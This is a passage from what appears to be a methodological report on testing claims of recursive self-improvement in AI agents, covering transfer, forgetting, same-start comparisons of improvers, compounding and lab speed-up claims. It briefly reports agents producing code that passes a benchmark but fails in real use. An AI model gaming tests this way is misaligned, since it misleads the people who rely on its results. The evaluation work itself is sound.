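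On SWE-bench, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered the starting agent's score from 20.0% to 19.0% but raised the evolved agent's score from 50.0% to 59.5%. The newer model helped only when the agent had the better tools. If a provider updates its model during a run, developers need all four scores to separate the effect of the update from that of the self-improvement loop.

Knowledge can also enter through prompts. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the logs and chose what each agent should build next. Its prompt contained advice from the researchers, such as keeping tools general and avoiding endless loops. For SWE-bench, it also contained the benchmark's private tests for the failed task and their results. The agents had no access to these tests while solving tasks, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign of memorised answers when they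 inspected the changes. But none of their ablations removed the advice or the tests, so how much these contributed to the gain is unknown.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested one kind of human input by starting 30 searches from a human researcher's idea and 30 without one. The two groups performed about equally well. This is much better evidence than their ablation of the forum because it includes so many runs. As Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out, it still doesn't show that the agents could do without human knowledge, because the agents in both groups began by reading the same survey of published research.

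Developers can check the effect of their own prompts more easily by giving the hints in them directly to version 0. If the coding agent fixes 38 audit bugs as soon as its instructions include those hints, then 7 of the 11 extra bugs could have been fixed without the loop.

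## Checking that the gain carries over and lasts

Even if an ablation traces most of the coding agent's gain to its string-replacement tool, the developers don't know how widely the tool helps. They have tried it only on Python bugs, with one language model, over ten rounds. A gain transfers if it also appears on tasks, models or settings that weren't used to develop it. A gain is retained if it persists in later rounds and the agent keeps its earlier abilities.

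### Moving away from the development tasks

Developers can test for transfer in steps, each further from the conditions in which the loop worked.

| What changes | In the coding example | What it would suggest if the gain disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks, but not their kind | 100 fresh Python bugs | The loop fitted the development bugs or kept lucky versions |
| The family of tasks | Adding features to Python programs | The changes help only with fixing bugs |
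| The base model | The same harness and bugs with another company's model | The changes make up for a weakness of one model |
| The language or tools | Bugs in Rust, with different testing software | The changes rely on details of Python |

The order is approximate. A string-replacement tool should work as well in Rust as in Python, but it may be useless to a model that never rewrites whole files. Changing one thing at a time is best, because a failure on Rust bugs with a new model could be due to either the language or the model.

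Version 0 must take every test too. If it fixes 25% of the Rust bugs and the final agent also fixes 25%, none of the gain has carried over. The further tests also need more tasks than the original, since usually only part of a gain carries over. On 100 bugs, the agent's gain of 11 percentage points had a standard error of about 5, so a test of the same size would often miss a gain half as large. With 400 tasks, the standard error falls to about 2.5 percentage points.

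*SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) offers a ready-made series of such tests. It generates games from templates with adjustable difficulty and measures gains at five levels, G0 to G4, of increasing distance from the training conditions. Existing methods' gains were inconsistent across levels, so a good result near the training conditions doesn't reliably predict results further from them.

### Freezing the system

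Before a transfer test, the developers save the agent's code, prompts, notes and settings, record the model version and publish a hash of the files. They use only development results to choose which version to save. They then switch off the improver and start every test task with a new copy of the saved agent. Otherwise the agent could learn from earlier test tasks, and its score would include gains made during the test.

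Some adaptation is unavoidable, because an agent that runs Python tests needs a different command for Rust. The developers should write any adapters before the test and give the same ones to both versions of the agent.

### Four systems on new scientific tasks

In *RecurSciBench*, Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026) froze their systems in this way. They took four self-improving agents, all using the model GLM-5.3-Flash, and let each learn separately from six collections of scientific tasks, which produced 24 evolved versions. They then compared each version with its original agent on 20 new modelling tasks from physics, chemistry, life sciences and earth and space sciences, with up to three runs per task.

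The tasks had different measures of error, so they converted each result to

*q* = *e*<sub>ref</sub> / (*e*<sub>ref</sub> + *e*),

where *e* is the result's distance from a perfect score and *e*<sub>ref</sub> is the same distance for a reference solution. Matching the reference gives 0.5, and a perfect result gives 1.

The 24 overall changes ranged from −3.34% to +2.62%, and half were negative. Every evolved version did worse than the original on at least 8 of the 20 tasks. Learning that had no effect would produce much the same pattern, with about half the versions declining and a typical version doing worse on 10 tasks. None of the changes reaches two standard errors when calculated from the variation between repeated runs. One agent, SIA-H, declined in all six cases, but all six comparisons used the same runs of the original agent, so unusually good luck in those runs would have made every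 result look worse. The study is good evidence that these agents gained little general skill, but much weaker evidence that learning made them worse overall.

Hyperagents, which can edit its own improvement procedure, learned to submit the simplest of several models whenever their validation scores were nearly tied, which guarded against overfitting during development. One new task was to predict the flow of carbon dioxide in a missing year from weather data, with only three earlier years to learn from. With so little data, the validation scores were so imprecise that a plain historical average counted as nearly tied. Two of the three runs submitted that average and ignored the weather, and the third gave it partial weight. All three scored below every run of the original agent.

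A rule can also help in a different field from the one where an agent learned it. EvoScientist learned from chemistry tasks to make its validation resemble the final test. Its chemistry score stayed at 0.50, but its physics score rose from 0.505 to 0.541, mostly because of two tasks that required predictions beyond the observed range. A test restricted to chemistry would have missed the benefit. Xu and colleagues used only one base model, so it is unknown whether a stronger model would apply such rules with better judgement.

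### Development scores against unfamiliar benchmarks

The more closely a self-improvement loop studies its failures, the more important it is to test the resulting system on other tasks. The coding system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) keeps a pool of failed tasks and can show its editor how agents from different lineages handled the same task. This makes each edit better informed, but it also gives the editor more task-specific details to fit.

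In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how much of such a gain carries over to new tasks. They ran five methods that evolve a harness around a frozen model, Claude Opus 4.8. Each method started with the same harness, could test the same number of candidates and used the same 120 legal tasks. They then tested the final harnesses on 40 other legal tasks and on three unfamiliar benchmarks of professional work.

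| Harness | Development tasks | New legal tasks | Average of three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

All five methods kept a gain of about 2 points on new legal tasks. On the other benchmarks, only RRSI, the researchers' own method, clearly beat the original harness, even though it had the lowest development score of the five. Methods are best compared on the same benchmark. Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare because the original harness could gain at most 10.6 points on the development tasks but 60 on the others.

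RRSI limits how many edits a proposal can combine, and the limit tightens as the run goes on. A separate model rejects edits that mention details of the development tasks. A candidate that costs more to run must show a large enough gain to justify the expense. Removing all of RRSI's restrictions on the search raised the development score to 92.8 but lowered the average on the other benchmarks to 40.3.

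The finding would be stronger with margins of error and a control that gave the original harness the same token allowance as RRSI's. RRSI's harness used 55% more tokens per attempt, and the original might have done better with that many. But extra tokens can't be the whole explanation, because the unrestricted version used even more and gained almost nothing outside the development tasks.

### Changing the model

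The best evidence that a harness can help several models comes from *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study at the company Weco AI. It describes AIDE², a loop that rewrites a research agent's code and keeps a rewrite if it raises a score hidden from the agent. In an eight-day run, the loop kept seven of 99 proposed rewrites. Every research agent in the loop ran on Gemini 3 Flash.

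They then ran the original and final agents with two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on a budget of $20 per run. On ALE-Bench, a set of long programming contests in optimisation, the final agent did better with all three models. With Gemini 3 Flash it scored 1,858, ahead of the 1,796 the original agent scored with the much more expensive Fable 5. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the gains were smaller, and with Fable 5 the difference was within one standard error. A strong model may already do some of what the new harness does.

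The final agent's advantage on ALE-Bench comes partly from using short summaries of its history. The original agent put its entire history into every prompt, and 48 of its runs ended early because the prompt exceeded the model's limit. Summarizing is a real improvement, but its value depends on how long the runs are and how much text the model can take in.

Srikanth and colleagues also changed the tasks and the model together. With GPT-5.4 on FML-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the average improvement the agent achieved rose from 15.0% to 19.9%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on a weather-forecasting problem, the gain in forecasting skill rose from 0.26 to 0.79, though this was a single task with three runs per agent. The loop used neither weather forecasting nor these models, so the gains are unlikely to come from fitting its tasks. However, all the agents in these tests came from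 one run of AIDE², so the results show that this agent's abilities transfer, but not that the loop would reliably produce another like it.

Xia and colleagues tried a smaller change of model. They evolved a coding harness with Gemini 3.5 Flash, raising the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 64.6 to 78.7. The same harness raised the score of the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 11.2 to 14.6. But both models were tested on the same 89 tasks that the loop had used, and the weaker model's gain amounts to about three of them. On new tasks, from SWE-bench Verified, the harness raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score by 2.2 points.

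### Testing whether a gain lasts

A retention test repeats the same audit on versions from scheduled rounds, such as 0, 5 and 10 in the coding example. The developers should save these versions during the run and audit them all afterwards, so that the audit scores can't influence the loop and every version runs on the same release of the base model.

The audit should include abilities that the loop was not trying to improve. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists safeguards that self-modifying agents need, including isolated versions, a way to roll back changes, and regression testing, which checks that old functions still work. For the coding agent, the old abilities could include explaining code and refusing to run destructive commands. Unplanned changes can also be improvements. In a separate test on graphics-chip programs, AIDE²'s original agent produced code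 in 55% of cases that ran fast in the benchmark but crashed or lost most of its advantage in real use. For the final agent, this fell to 32%, though the loop had never selected for it.

The developers also restart the system from its saved files on a clean machine. Suppose the coding agent fixes 42 bugs at the end of the run but only 35 after a restart. Then 7 of its 11 extra fixes depended on something outside the saved files, perhaps a note in the conversation or a file in a temporary folder. The agent did fix those 7 bugs, but the loop did not save the improvement that made the fixes possible.

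### Measuring forgetting

Forgetting on a task is the best earlier score minus the final score. If *a<sub>j,t</sub>* is the score on task *j* after round *t*, and *T* is the last round, then

*F<sub>j</sub>* = max(*a*<sub>*j*,0</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*j*,*T*−1</sub>) − *a*<sub>*j*,*T*</sub>.

A negative value means the system finished with its best score yet. The example below uses invented percentages for audits at rounds 0, 5 and 10.

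| Task | Round 0 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 31 | 37 | 42 | −5 |
| Adding features | 24 | 30 | 45 | −15 |
| Reorganising code | 40 | 46 | 41 | 5 |
| Writing tests | 52 | 55 | 49 | 6 |
| Explaining code | 63 | 62 | 58 | 5 |
| Average | 42 | 46 | 47 | −0.8 |

The average score rises at every audit, yet the final agent scores below its earlier best on three of the five tasks. Comparing only rounds 0 and 10 would not show the loss in reorganising code, because the final score on that task is still a point above the first. Average forgetting does not show these losses either, because it is negative, so developers should publish the whole table.

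Combined indices can hide declines in the same way. The index in *RSIGym* (2026) measures the share of the possible improvement achieved on each of five benchmarks and averages the results. Each share is (*s* − *s*<sub>0</sub>)/(1 − *s*<sub>0</sub>), where *s*<sub>0</sub> is the original score and *s* is the new one. A rise from 20% to 52% counts as +0.4 and a fall from 80% to 74% as −0.3, so the two average to a small gain of 0.05.

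The forgetting measure tends to overstate forgetting because it uses the best of several earlier scores, which is partly luck, as was the winning score in the loop where nothing improved. With 100 tasks per row, scores near 50% and independent errors, a system whose ability never changes will show an average of 2.8 points of forgetting after two earlier audits and 7.7 after ten. Repeating the same tasks reduces this bias, but losses of 5 or 6 points in the invented table could still be mostly chance. It is fairer to pick the best earlier version using half of the tasks and measure the drop on the other half.

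### Gains that shrink or stop

In *ECG-RSI*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In each of three rounds, they used the model's errors on 3,000 feedback questions to design new training data. They trained three candidates, each with 10,000 extra questions, and kept the one that did best on a separate selection set. They kept seven outside benchmarks out of these choices.

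| Round | Errors on 3,000 feedback questions | Average on seven outside benchmarks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,189 | 30.15 | |
| 1 | 983 | 43.22 | 13.07 |
| 2 | 803 | 46.23 | 3.01 |
| 3 | 640 | 46.61 | 0.38 |

Errors on the feedback questions fell fairly steadily, by 206, 180 and 163, while the outside gains almost disappeared. The later rounds probably taught the model things that mattered mainly for the feedback questions. If it had simply run out of easy improvements, progress on those questions should have slowed sharply too. But on LUDB, a dataset outside the seven, accuracy rose by 7.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points, so the outside gains did not shrink everywhere.

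In the third round, the average score across the seven benchmarks rose, although scores on four of them fell. The largest drop was 1.37 points, on a question-answering benchmark. These changes are small relative to the standard deviation of the average after the first round, which was 1.4 points, so neither the last gain nor the declines are established.

*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that design training data for another model. Some of the trained models did no better than the untrained one, especially on difficult science questions and on software tasks in several languages. Later revisions often failed to improve on the best version a search had found, and some scored lower. A search's final score can at most equal its best score, which makes a lower final score less concerning. The size of the drop on fresh tasks would better measure how much a search had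 lost.

Some gains last longer. *The Trinity* (2026) describes an agent that works with text and images. Over four rounds, its average score rose from 39.1 to 73.2 on the benchmarks used for training and from 42.1 to 64.1 on unseen ones. Most of the gain came in the first round, but the other three added 6.4 points on the unseen benchmarks. The score on one task, a game called Eleusis, fell from 82.2 to 81.1.

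### When a narrow gain is enough

A system that improves only at fixing Python bugs has still improved, and a claim limited to Python bugs doesn't require evidence about Rust. A claim of general intelligence does require evidence across many kinds of task. A hospital using a model to read electrocardiograms has no reason to care whether it can also write code. It would care, however, if the model got worse at recognising one heart condition while improving on others, so even a narrow claim requires a retention test across everything it covers.

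The developers must state which tasks their claim covers before they run the transfer tests. Narrowing the claim afterwards to the tasks where the gain survived would be HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known).

It is harder to tell whether a narrow gain makes a system better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues argue that it does in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because an agent there modifies itself by editing code, so a better coder should be better at improving itself. This is plausible, and coding is more closely linked to self-improvement than reading electrocardiograms is. But repairing a known bug and deciding what an agent lacks are different tasks, and skill at one may not carry over to the other. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a separate model did much of the work of deciding what the agent lacked. Higher coding scores therefore support a claim about coding, but a claim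 about better self-improvement needs a separate transfer test.

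## Testing whether the improver itself got better

The round-ten coding agent fixes more bugs than version 0, but the instructions now used to propose its changes may be no better than the original ones. A same-start comparison tests this by giving the original and current improvers the same system to work on. Data from even a long ordinary run can't replace this comparison.

### What a run leaves out

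Let *g*(*s*, *I*) be the average audited gain when improver *I* works on system *s* with a fixed budget. To compare an earlier improver *I* with a later one *I′*, we need both *g*(*s*, *I*) and *g*(*s*, *I′*) for the same *s*. A run doesn't provide both, because the original improver works only on version 0 and the round-ten improver works only on version ten.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver raises A's score by 0.1 on average and B's by 0.8, so all improvers are equally good. If a run pairs the earlier improver with A and the later one with B, the later improver looks eight times as good, but the whole difference of 0.7 comes from the starting systems. The run tests only two of the four possible pairings of improver and system.

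| | Earlier improver | Later improver |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.1 | not observed |
| System B | not observed | 0.8 |

If the later improver would also have gained 0.1 on A, and the earlier one 0.8 on B, the two improvers perform identically on these systems. If the later improver would have gained 0.8 on A, and the earlier one only 0.1 on B, the later improver is far better. The run produces the same data in both cases. Comparing only systems with equal starting scores doesn't help, because A and B already have equal starting scores. B might be a capable system that gives all its answers in the wrong format, so one small repair could raise its score without making it more capable.

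If each system always comes with the same improver, more runs only measure the two known values more precisely. This is nearly the case for loops that change their improver only through their own retained edits, although two runs may by chance reach the same system with different improvers and supply the missing comparison. Researchers can also replace that comparison with assumptions about how gains depend on the system, but then the conclusion is only as reliable as those assumptions.

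### How to run a same-start comparison

The developers of the coding agent could compare its original and round-ten improvers as follows.

1. They save each improver's code, instructions, memory and model version, and prevent both improvers from changing during the test.
2. They choose the starting systems in advance and give both improvers identical copies. One starting system supports a claim about that system only. For a broader claim, they could declare a set, such as versions 0, 5 and 10 and an agent from an unrelated run.
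3. They give both improvers the same development bugs and equal budgets.
4. They run each improver several times on every starting system.
5. They audit the resulting agents on held-out bugs, always testing the checkpoint named in the plan.
6. They report the average difference with its uncertainty.

For *m* starting systems *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s<sub>m</sub>*, the quantity to report is

*D* = (1/*m*) × Σ [*g*(*s<sub>i</sub>*, *I′*) − *g*(*s<sub>i</sub>*, *I*)].

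The developers should also publish the difference for each starting system, because an improver that has adapted to advanced agents may do worse on version 0.

Everything except the improver must be identical, and equal scores are not enough. Chen and colleagues rejected a comparison in a system called SwarmRSI for this reason. One arm inherited research notes from earlier work and the other began without any. The notes contained parts of solutions to the new tasks, so the first arm had a head start on the answers as well as any advantage in method.

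Suppose five runs of the original improver from version 0 gain 11, 8, 0, 13 and 5 bugs, and five runs of the round-ten improver gain 14, 9, 6, 15 and 11. The averages are 7.4 and 11, so the difference, *D*, is 3.6. The 95% interval for *D* runs from about −3 to 10, so these runs don't establish whether the later improver is better.

Pairing the runs, as with a matched control, can narrow the interval a great deal. If these runs were paired in the order given, the differences within pairs would be 3, 1, 6, 2 and 6, and the interval would shrink to about 1 to 6. Real pairs will rarely match this closely.

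### Letting the improver change, or freezing it

Many researchers run the whole loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with the original improver frozen. This measures how much letting the improver change helps over a full run. It doesn't compare an earlier and a later improver on the same system, because the two runs are soon working on different systems.

These two questions can have different answers. A loop may benefit from changing its improver to suit each stage, even if the final improver would do badly on version 0. Or the final improver may be much better than the original but appear too late for the loop to benefit much.

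Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) carried out both kinds of experiment in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent that solves problems and a meta agent that edits the whole program, including itself. The surrounding loop is similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The researchers ran each version of the loop five times, for 100 iterations each time, on two jobs at once: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot.

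| Version | Paper review, median test score | Robot rewards, median test score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original meta agent frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Meta agent can change | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Letting the meta agent change clearly helped on both jobs. The gain on paper review looks dramatic partly because the starting agent didn't produce answers in the required format, so it scored zero regardless of its judgement. In at least half of the runs with a frozen meta agent, the best agent still scored zero. On robot rewards, where the starting agent sometimes produced a usable answer, the frozen version achieved about half of the full gain.

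The researchers then transferred evolved agents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. A frozen meta agent produced *k* new agents, and the researchers chose the one with the best validation score. They defined imp@*k* as that agent's test score minus the starting agent's test score. Chen and colleagues did not count this as a same-start comparison, because the experiment they examined transferred the task agent along with the meta agent. The version of *Hyperagents* dated 3 November 2026 also includes experiments that transfer each of the two alone.

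| Parts taken from earlier runs | Median gain after 50 iterations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The "meta agent only" and "neither" cases both start with the original task agent and allow 50 iterations, so comparing them shows whether the evolved meta agent is a better improver. It was much better at improving that task agent. It had developed ways to record the scores of earlier versions and keep notes on what had worked, which should be useful on almost any job. However, it may have used more tokens per iteration, because it could read its own notes.

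The starting task agent again scored zero because of its output format, much like system B in the two-state example. Much of the gain of 0.620 may have come from fixing the format. The wide interval for the task agent alone also suggests that the original meta agent sometimes fixed it and then made large gains. Starting both meta agents from a task agent that already works would be more informative. Zhang and colleagues did start an evolved meta agent from a good existing grader, ProofAutoGrader, and it raised the grader's test score from 0.670 to 0.700. But they compared the result only with ProofAutoGrader, so it is unknown whether the original meta agent would have done as well.

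### STOP and MetaRSI

Eric Zelikman and colleagues made an early same-start comparison with STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer (2023–24). STOP's improver is a program that uses a language model to improve other programs, and it can also work on its own source code. The improver is separate from the tasks, so it is easy to swap. The researchers gave the original and self-improved versions the same tasks, initial solution and budget. The self-improved version did better with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, so a claim that an improver got better has to name the model it runs on.

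Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the comparison within a longer process in *MetaRSI / RSI2*. Their system can change a model's training data, harness or weights. A scheduler chooses which to change next, and another layer revises the scheduler's policy after each term, which is a complete period of improvement. The model being improved, a small version of Qwen3.5, does all of this work itself.

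After the first term, they made two copies of the improved system. The original improver worked on one copy and the revised improver on the other, with the same budget and the same sealed test sets. The original raised scores by 4.9 points on average, and the revised one raised them by 7.2. The revised improver was ahead on all four benchmarks, by 1.6 and 1.7 points on two sets of coding tasks, 2.6 on science questions and 3.3 on competition mathematics.

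The design isolates the improver well, but the advantage is only 2.3 points. Each figure is an average of five runs, so in an ordinary unpaired test the difference would be significant at the 5% level only if the standard deviation between runs was below about 1.6 points. The same runs produced the results on all four benchmarks, so their agreement adds less support than agreement between separate runs would.

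The result also applies to one particular starting system. The revision drew on the record of the first term, which had produced that system, so the revised improver may have suited it unusually well. Giving both improvers a system from an unrelated run would test this. Tan and colleagues counted the resources used to revise the improver in a separate budget, so the comparison doesn't show whether the extra points justified them.

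### AIDE² and Weco AI's announcement

Weco AI's AIDE² rewrites the code of a research agent, and the rewritten agents did better on tasks outside the loop. But the agent doing the rewriting stayed the same throughout the main run. AIDE<sub>human</sub>, which Weco's staff had developed over two years, wrote all 99 proposals.

Srikanth and colleagues tested the improver separately in what they call an ignition test. Both arms of the test started from AIDE<sub>47</sub>, the agent that the loop had accepted at step 47. In one arm AIDE<sub>47</sub> also proposed the changes, and in the other AIDE<sub>human</sub> proposed them. Each arm had three runs of 50 steps.

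The average final score was 0.780 when AIDE<sub>47</sub> was the improver and 0.782 when AIDE<sub>human</sub> was. The runs with AIDE<sub>47</sub> approached their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the runs with AIDE<sub>human</sub>, which might mean that AIDE<sub>47</sub> improves agents faster. Srikanth and colleagues call the results inconclusive and claim no advantage for either agent.

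With three runs per arm, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about three times the standard deviation between runs. It could easily miss a moderately better or worse improver. The final scores also come from the tasks that the loop used to choose its changes, which inflates both scores. The inflation is probably similar for both, so it should affect the difference between them less.

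Being better at research did not clearly make AIDE<sub>47</sub> better at improving research agents. It had no detectable advantage over AIDE<sub>human</sub> when it ran the improvement loop. With equal budgets on outside benchmarks, however, it scored 1,713 to AIDE<sub>human</sub>'s 1,511 in programming contests and 0.730 to 0.708 in machine-learning competitions. It also gained about twice as much forecasting skill on the weather problem, and the two were about equal on machine-learning research tasks.

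In July 2026, Weco AI announced "The First Evidence of Recursive Self-Improvement". Srikanth and colleagues use "recursive self-improvement" to mean that each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next step edits, and the main run supports a claim of recursive self-improvement in that sense. If the term means that the improver got better, only the ignition test is relevant, and it doesn't support the claim. "First" is hard to defend under either definition, because the Darwin Gödel Machine had already built on its own rewrites and STOP had already compared an original improver with a self-improved one.

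### What compounding would add

A better improver does not necessarily lead to accelerating progress. Compounding means the advantage of each new improver over the last keeps growing. Testing for compounding requires a series of comparisons in which each new improver and the previous one start from the same point.

Suppose the developers save the original improver and three later generations, then let each work on version 0 with the same budget. The table shows the audited gain, measured in bugs, for two invented outcomes, with the change from the previous generation in brackets.

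| Improver | Outcome with compounding | Outcome without compounding |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 6 |
| Generation 1 | 8 (+2) | 9 (+3) |
| Generation 2 | 11 (+3) | 11 (+2) |
| Generation 3 | 15 (+4) | 12 (+1) |

Each generation is better than the last in both outcomes, but the size of the improvement grows only in the first. An ordinary run might show shrinking gains in either case, because the easy bugs run out. Even the first outcome would support a claim about only three generations.

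Costs can change the conclusion. If the three generations cost $1,000, $2,000 and $4,000 to create, the steps of 2, 3 and 4 bugs are 2, 1.5 and 1 extra bugs per $1,000. Each generation would improve by more than the last, but each extra bug would cost more.

Growth in the steps is also very hard to measure. The increase from the first step to the last is

(15 − 11) − (8 − 6) = 2 bugs.

This comparison combines four averages, like the interaction between two components in an ablation, so its standard error is again 2*s*/√*n*. With five runs of each improver and a standard deviation of 5 bugs between runs, the standard error is 4.5 bugs, more than twice the effect. Detecting the effect with 80% probability would take about 200 runs of each improver, or 800 in all. Pairing would reduce the number of runs needed, but a convincing test of compounding will usually need much larger effects or very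 cheap runs.

MetaRSI's longer runs show how easily accumulating gains can be mistaken for compounding. Over five terms, the system gained 26.2 points when it could revise its improver and 20.7 when it could not. The advantage within each term shrank from 2.3 points in term two (gains of 7.2 against 4.9) to 0.7 in term five (1.4 against 0.7). Tan and colleagues call this compounding and point out that the total gap widened every term, but the total gap widens whenever the revisable improver gains more in a term, even if its advantage is smaller than before.

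These figures also don't prove that its improver stopped getting better. After term two, the paths held different systems, and the one that had already gained more probably had less left to gain. To compare the improvers fairly, Tan and colleagues would need to copy a single system at each later term and give it to both. They also say that gains compound on six leading models whose harnesses were improved for three terms. The average gains were 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points, so they added up but shrank each term, on a benchmark where the models' average score had already reached 91.3%.

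The evidence from *Hyperagents* is weaker still. Zhang and colleagues continued the loop on mathematics grading for 200 iterations, now letting the meta agent change. The median score was 0.640 when they started from evolved hyperagents and 0.610 when they started from the original agent, a difference that was not statistically significant. They present accumulation across runs as a finding in the abstract, but when discussing this comparison they write only that self-improvements "can potentially accumulate". They also say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

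### When the improver and the system are the same thing

Same-start comparisons require separating the improver from the system it improves, and critics can object that this is often impossible. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that fixes bugs also edits its own code. A language model that writes its own training data uses the same weights to answer questions and to produce the data, so nobody can put the later model's skill at writing data into the earlier model without changing how the earlier model answers questions. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume in their argument that the improver and the system can be separated.

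The learner's role can often be separated from the improver's even when one component serves both. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Han, Luo and colleagues (2026) separate them by what the component does. A robot's world model, which predicts the results of actions, belongs to the learner when the robot uses it to plan a movement and to the improver when it generates practice data for training.

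For a language model, researchers could use two copies of the earlier model as students. The earlier model would write training data for one student and the later model for the other, with equal budgets and the same training method. If the later model's student does better in an audit, the later model is the better improver at writing training data. Chen and colleagues list several similar experiments. In one, Ishibashi and colleagues had generators from three successive iterations work on the same seed model. In another, Lee and colleagues compared two generations of a model as designers of workflows for the same tasks. The ignition test also separates roles, since AIDE<sub>47</sub> was both the system being improved and, in one arm, the improver.

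A test on a shared student could understate how well a model improves itself, because the model may write data that suits its own weights but helps an earlier model less. If researchers can't separate the roles of improver and student, they can still compare two whole systems by the quality of their successors. They could then conclude that one system leads to better successors, but not that its improver is the reason.

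### Comparing improvers on robots

Robots make the separation harder because they also gather their own experience. Suppose a robot keeps dropping objects, and its improver responds by collecting more examples of objects slipping. The revised improver may be better at collecting data, better at learning from it, or both.

Han and colleagues propose two comparisons to distinguish these possibilities. In a common-data comparison, both improvers receive the same recorded experience, so any difference comes from how they use it. In an interactive comparison, each improver collects its own experience, so better data collection counts as well. The robot from the example might show no gain in the common-data comparison and a large one in the interactive one, which would mean its improver had learned what to practise.

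In both designs, the learners start with the same policy (the controller that turns observations into movements), the same memory and the same statistics for scaling their inputs. The update code and any memory about how to improve belong to the improver and move with it. Researchers have to decide in advance what belongs to the learner and what belongs to the improver, since assigning a useful memory to the wrong one could create or hide a difference.

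Identical starting systems are also hard to arrange in hardware. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* points out that grippers wear, calibration drifts, and restoring old software doesn't repair a damaged object. If the original improver used the robot for a week before the revised one, the revised improver would start with a more worn robot. Alternating short sessions of the two improvers would spread the wear more evenly, although each trial would still require robot time and supervision.

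The physical studies in that review have not yet isolated a gain from recursion. The review sets a stricter standard than a single same-start comparison. The system must use what it retained from earlier repairs to make a better next revision, and the improved improver must then help produce its own next improvement. The review proposes a two-round experiment because a single round can't show whether a better improver goes on to improve itself.

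## Claims that AI is speeding up a laboratory's research

Developers can compare two improvers fairly because they can give each one a copy of the same agent. Nobody can copy a company, so a laboratory that uses AI has no twin doing the same research without it. A claim that AI speeds up the laboratory is a claim about the ratio

*A* = *r*<sub>AI</sub> / *r*<sub>0</sub>,

where *r*<sub>AI</sub> is the actual pace of its research and *r*<sub>0</sub> is the pace it would have today without AI. Researchers can measure the first pace but have to estimate the second.

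The usual estimate of *r*<sub>0</sub> is the laboratory's own pace in earlier years. This can exaggerate the effect of AI, because the laboratory may also have hired more people, bought more computers or had better ideas. It can also understate the effect. If progress gets harder as the easy ideas run out, the laboratory would have slowed down without AI, so keeping its old pace would be a gain.

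### From one person's speed to a laboratory's

Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code, and AI makes that part of her work 12 times as fast. If projects still need the same mix of work, each takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, of the time it used to. She is about 1.8 times as fast overall, and would be only twice as fast even if AI wrote the code instantly.

The effect on the whole laboratory is usually smaller still. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes overall AI progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the staff's work, and better training methods depend on computing power for experiments as well as on that work. Better methods account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data. A claim that AI has made people "four times as fast" therefore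 means little unless it is clear which of these speeds it refers to.

### Five kinds of evidence

The table ranks the main kinds of evidence for a claim about a laboratory's overall pace, starting with the weakest.

| Evidence | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | How much faster people think they are | People misjudge their own speed |
| Output counts, such as merged code | How much the staff produce | More output may not mean more research |
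| Randomised trials on single tasks | How AI changes the time a task takes | The tasks may be a small part of research |
| Direct tests of agents on research | What AI can do largely on its own | AI may help people a great deal without being able to work alone |
| Trends in the capability of the laboratory's models | How quickly the final product improves | Something other than AI may have changed the trend |

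The ranking applies only to this claim. A randomised trial is much better than a capability trend at showing that AI caused a change, but it covers far less of a laboratory's work. METR (2026) pointed out that trends lag behind events, because a gain appears only once a finished model has it, and that working out AI's share of the gain requires separate estimates of how much human research and training compute contributed.

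### Staff surveys and METR's developer trial

Anthropic's staff report very large gains. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites a company survey from March 2026 in which the median answer was that AI had multiplied a person's output by four. In October, staff voted with emoji in informal polls on Slack, a messaging service. On average they said that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast, as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

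In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. METR criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It recommended a larger sample and finer response options. These changes would help, but staff would still have to guess how fast they would have worked without AI.

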